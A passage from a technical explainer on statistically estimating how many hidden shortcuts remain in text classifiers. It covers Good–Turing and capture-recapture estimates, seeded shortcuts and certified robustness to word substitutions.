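because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean tests, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. This is a certificate in the sense of a stated statistical bound, but it certifies a rate and not the absence of shortcuts.

Such a test can easily miss a rare shortcut. If the shortcut's cue occurs once in 50,000 texts, the chance that it is missing from all 3,000 test texts is (1 − 1/50,000)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 94%. Yet the cue would appear about 20 times a day in a service that classifies a million texts a day. The tester would need about 150,000 texts to have a 95% chance of seeing the cue at least once, and the model might still classify that text correctly for other reasons.

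The bound depends on three assumptions, and it is too low whenever one of them fails:

- The tests are a random sample of the texts that the model will meet in use. Tests from the original dataset may be easier.
- The tester recognises every failure. A wrong label in the test set can hide one.
- The tests are new. If the developer has repaired the model on these texts, or tried several versions and kept the one that passed, the result is no longer a fair sample.

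A bound based on deliberately difficult tests is usually too high, because the model probably fails more often on them than in ordinary use. This is not certain, though, since a search that concentrates on negation may never include the texts where a name affects the model's output.

### How many failures are of a new kind

Most models fail some of their tests, and the failures themselves contain information about what is missing. Suppose a developer sorts 400 failures by apparent cause and finds 12 that are the only one of their kind. If the developer set aside any one failure, its kind would be missing from the other 399 in 12 cases out of 400. About 3% of further failures should therefore be of a kind not yet seen. This is the Good–Turing estimate:

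probability of a new kind = (kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

Ecologists use a formula to estimate how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a new species. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this formula to fuzzing, in which software generates huge numbers of inputs to make a program crash. Each input is treated as an animal, and the path it takes through the program's code as its species. If no input has caused a crash so far, any crash would have to come from a new path, so the chance that the next input takes a new path is an upper bound on the chance that it causes a crash.

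In one experiment, a fuzzer ran for a week on a program that reads images without finding a crash. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 447/63,600,000, or about 7 in a million. After a day the estimate had fallen to about 8 in ten million.

A second formula estimates how many kinds remain unseen. If f₁ kinds have occurred once and f₂ kinds have occurred twice, the estimate is approximately f₁²/(2f₂). In the example with 400 failures, where 12 kinds occurred once, the estimate would be 12²/(2 × 6) = 12 unseen kinds if 6 kinds had occurred twice.

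In Böhme's own figures, the fuzzer had found about 5,100 paths after one day, 95 of them once and 42 twice, which implies about 107 unseen paths. That estimate was far too low, because the fuzzer found nearly 300 more over the next six days. Böhme's fuzzer favours inputs similar to those that led to new paths, so its inputs are not a simple random sample. AdaTest's inputs are not a simple random sample either, because it builds each prompt from earlier failures.

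For shortcuts, the direction of the error depends on what goes wrong:

- If the failures came from a search that stayed close to earlier ones, too few will be the only one of their kind, and the estimate will be too low.
- If the person sorting the failures treats one shortcut as several kinds, the estimate will be too high. If they merge several shortcuts into one kind, it will be too low.
- A shortcut that has caused no errors in the sample's source, because its cue still matches the label there, adds nothing to the count. The estimate will be too low once the correlation breaks.

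The third problem is that an estimate based on AdaTest's failures would hold only for texts that GPT-3 tends to write in the chosen topics. Böhme warns of a similar limit in fuzzing, where the statistical claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate.

The total may also keep growing as the search continues. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) postulates that the number of known failure types in one field of use grows at most logarithmically with the number of failures observed. If the growth were exactly logarithmic and 3% of failures were still of a new type after the first 400, the next 400 would include about 8 new types. The next 800 would include about 8 more, as would each later doubling of the number of failures observed.

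### Two teams searching independently

Ecologists estimate the number of frogs in a pond by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later catching a second batch. Geer (2015) recommends this technique, called capture-recapture, for measuring computer security. A developer could use it by giving the same model to two teams that do not communicate.

Suppose one team finds 20 shortcuts, the other finds 15, and 6 are on both lists. The second team has found 6 of the first team's 20, or 30%. If it has also found 30% of all shortcuts, its 15 imply a total of

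20 × 15 / 6 = 50

Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29, which leaves 21 unseen.

The estimate is very uncertain because the numbers are so small. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) uses a corrected version, the Chapman estimate, which here gives 21 × 16/7 − 1 = 47. Its standard error is about 10, so the total could also plausibly be 30 or 65.

The calculation assumes that every shortcut is equally easy to find and that the teams' successes are independent. The table shows how the estimate changes with the overlap if the teams still find 20 and 15 shortcuts.

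| Situation | Shortcuts on both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| The assumptions hold | 6 | 50 |
| Both teams find mostly the obvious shortcuts | 10 | 30 |
| The teams search different topics | 3 | 100 |
| The teams describe three shared shortcuts so differently that nobody matches them | 3 | 100 |

The second row is the most worrying, because teams that use the same tools and read the same papers tend to find the same shortcuts. If the model had another 70 shortcuts that neither team's method could detect, the two lists and the estimate would stay the same.

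UNMASK's results suggest that agreement between two searches can overstate how complete they are. Two language models proposed nearly the same MNLI patterns, which would imply a nearly complete search under a capture-recapture estimate. But on toxic comments, UNMASK missed two known identity groups.

False alarms raise the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere"* points out that if one list is complete and correct, the estimate is too high by a factor of one over the other list's precision. For film reviews, only 32% of the words on Wang and colleagues' final list were real shortcuts. A list that inaccurate would make the estimate about three times too high.

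The estimate does not show when the assumptions fail. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a related method that uses three incomplete logs to estimate how many actions an AI agent took, including those missing from every log. In one simulation, records of actions that one of the logs could not show were a fifth more likely to go missing. The method's 95% intervals were hardly wider than before, but they contained the true number only 19% of the time.

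### Using planted shortcuts to measure the search

Planted shortcuts offer a way to estimate what a search tool misses without a second team. Suppose a developer plants 20 shortcuts, and the tool finds 16 of them along with 12 real ones. The tool has found 80% of the planted shortcuts. If it finds real ones at the same rate, the total number of real shortcuts is

12 / 0.8 = 15

so three remain unseen. Finding 16 of 20 is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%, which would put the total between 13 and 21.

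The estimate depends on planted shortcuts being as hard to find as real ones. Planted shortcuts are often easier to find, since researchers tend to plant strong, frequent cues made of one or two words. If the tool has found 12 real shortcuts, and those are only 40% of the total, there are 30 in total and 18 unseen. The type of cue also matters, since LIME found single words more reliably than ordered pairs in Filippova and Ebert's tests. A developer could plant several types of cue and calculate a separate rate for each, but that still leaves out types that nobody thought to plant.

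False alarms among the 12 real finds make the estimate too high. Planting can make the estimate too low for the original model, because a planted cue that predicts the label well may make the model less likely to learn a weaker real one.

A more realistic check is whether a method finds features that other researchers have listed. Wang and colleagues' method found nine of twelve gendered words in biographies, and UNMASK found six of eight identity groups. Both rates are 75%, but people had already found all of these features, so the rate for unknown ones could be lower.

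### Has anyone counted shortcuts this way?

Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture, Good–Turing or seeding estimate of the number of shortcuts left in a language model. Researchers have used similar methods on related problems. Theodoro describes one study that estimated how complete a language model's security audit was, and another that used several language models as judges to count wrong labels. The second study's intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) adapts the Good–Turing method to estimate how many different meanings a model's answers could have, including ones that have not yet appeared.

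The debugging experiments described earlier do not provide the counts needed for a capture-recapture estimate. According to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), the method requires knowing how many defects each inspector found alone and how many both found. CoDev's users started from AdaTest's examples, after AdaTest's users had repaired the failures they found. The second search was therefore not independent of the first, and most of the failures found in the first search were no longer there to find.

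Such estimates are hard to check even in ordinary software. Engineers have used capture-recapture on software inspections since Eick and colleagues applied it to 13 review sessions. *"Not Used Elsewhere"* notes that nobody knew the true number of defects in those sessions. A first test for shortcuts would need a model with many planted cues of varying difficulty, so that researchers could compare the estimate with the known total.

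### What can be proved about word substitutions

Researchers can replace estimates with proof for one narrow kind of change, swapping words for listed alternatives. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained sentiment classifiers whose answers provably stay the same under such swaps. In an ordinary classifier, replacing "found" with "discovered" in "I've finally found a movie worse than" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

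In Jia and colleagues' experiment, each word has at most eight substitutes with similar meanings, such as "movies" for "films". All the words in a review can change at once, so the median IMDb review has about 10³¹ versions, far too many to test individually. Jia and colleagues instead calculate a range that must contain the model's output for every version. They start with the range of values that each word and its substitutes can take, then work out how much each layer of the network could widen it.

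A toy model that adds up word scores shows the principle:

| Word | Score | Scores of its substitutes | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 2.0 | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| film | 0.0 | 0.2, −0.3 | −0.3 |

The lowest possible total is 0.2. If a total above zero means "positive", the model classifies all nine versions of "great film" as positive, so there is no need to check each one. In a real network, the calculated range is usually wider than the true one, so a review can fail this test even if the model would classify every version correctly. If a review passes, none of the listed substitutions can make the model misclassify it.

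Training the model to keep these ranges narrow made a large difference. The table shows results for a convolutional network, the best type of model, on 1,000 IMDb reviews. The attack searches for versions the model gets wrong, so the true share of reviews that withstand every substitution lies between the two figures.

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
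| With random substitutions added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| To keep the ranges narrow | 75.0% | 74.2% |

Obtaining the guarantee lowered accuracy on unchanged reviews to 81%, compared with 89% after ordinary training. Calculating the certificates took five seconds, while the attack took more than three hours.

Jia and colleagues used small networks, not fine-tuned language models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that in a large network such as BERT, the ranges widen at every layer until they are useless. *SAFER* (2020) avoids this problem by combining a model's predictions on many randomly altered versions of a text, a method that works with any model. It certified 87.35% accuracy for BERT on IMDb, compared with 79.74% for the earlier method. An ordinary BERT model scored 91% on unchanged reviews and 20.1% under attack.

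The 2022 paper reports certifying 76.45% on IMDb and 90.58% on Yelp, about 7 points above the next best method on each. Its IMDb figure is lower than the one in *SAFER*, so the test conditions must have differed and the two figures cannot be compared directly.

All these proofs cover only the substitutions on the list. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, 24,389 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary had no substitutes. The researchers could not simply make the list much broader, because chains of similar words soon connect opposites. When they grouped every word with its neighbours, and those neighbours with their own, "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible" ended up in one group of 19,122 words. Their proof also does not cover inserted or deleted words, or paraphrases that rearrange a sentence.

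A certified model can therefore still have a shortcut. Suppose the toy model gives "Ana Marsh" a score of 3, and her name has no substitutes. In "an odd film by Ana Marsh", "odd" and its substitutes score no lower than −1.5, and "film" and its substitutes score no lower than −0.3. The lowest possible total is 1.2, so no listed substitution can change the "positive" label. But the label depends on her name, because every version would be negative without it.

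A developer who suspected that the model relied on directors' names could list them all as substitutes for one another. A certificate would then prove that swapping one listed name for another never changes the answer on a given review. The mixed rule would fail certification on hedged reviews, because a different name could reverse its answer. But each certificate applies to only one review, so the developer would still have to think of listing the names and include hedged reviews in the test set.
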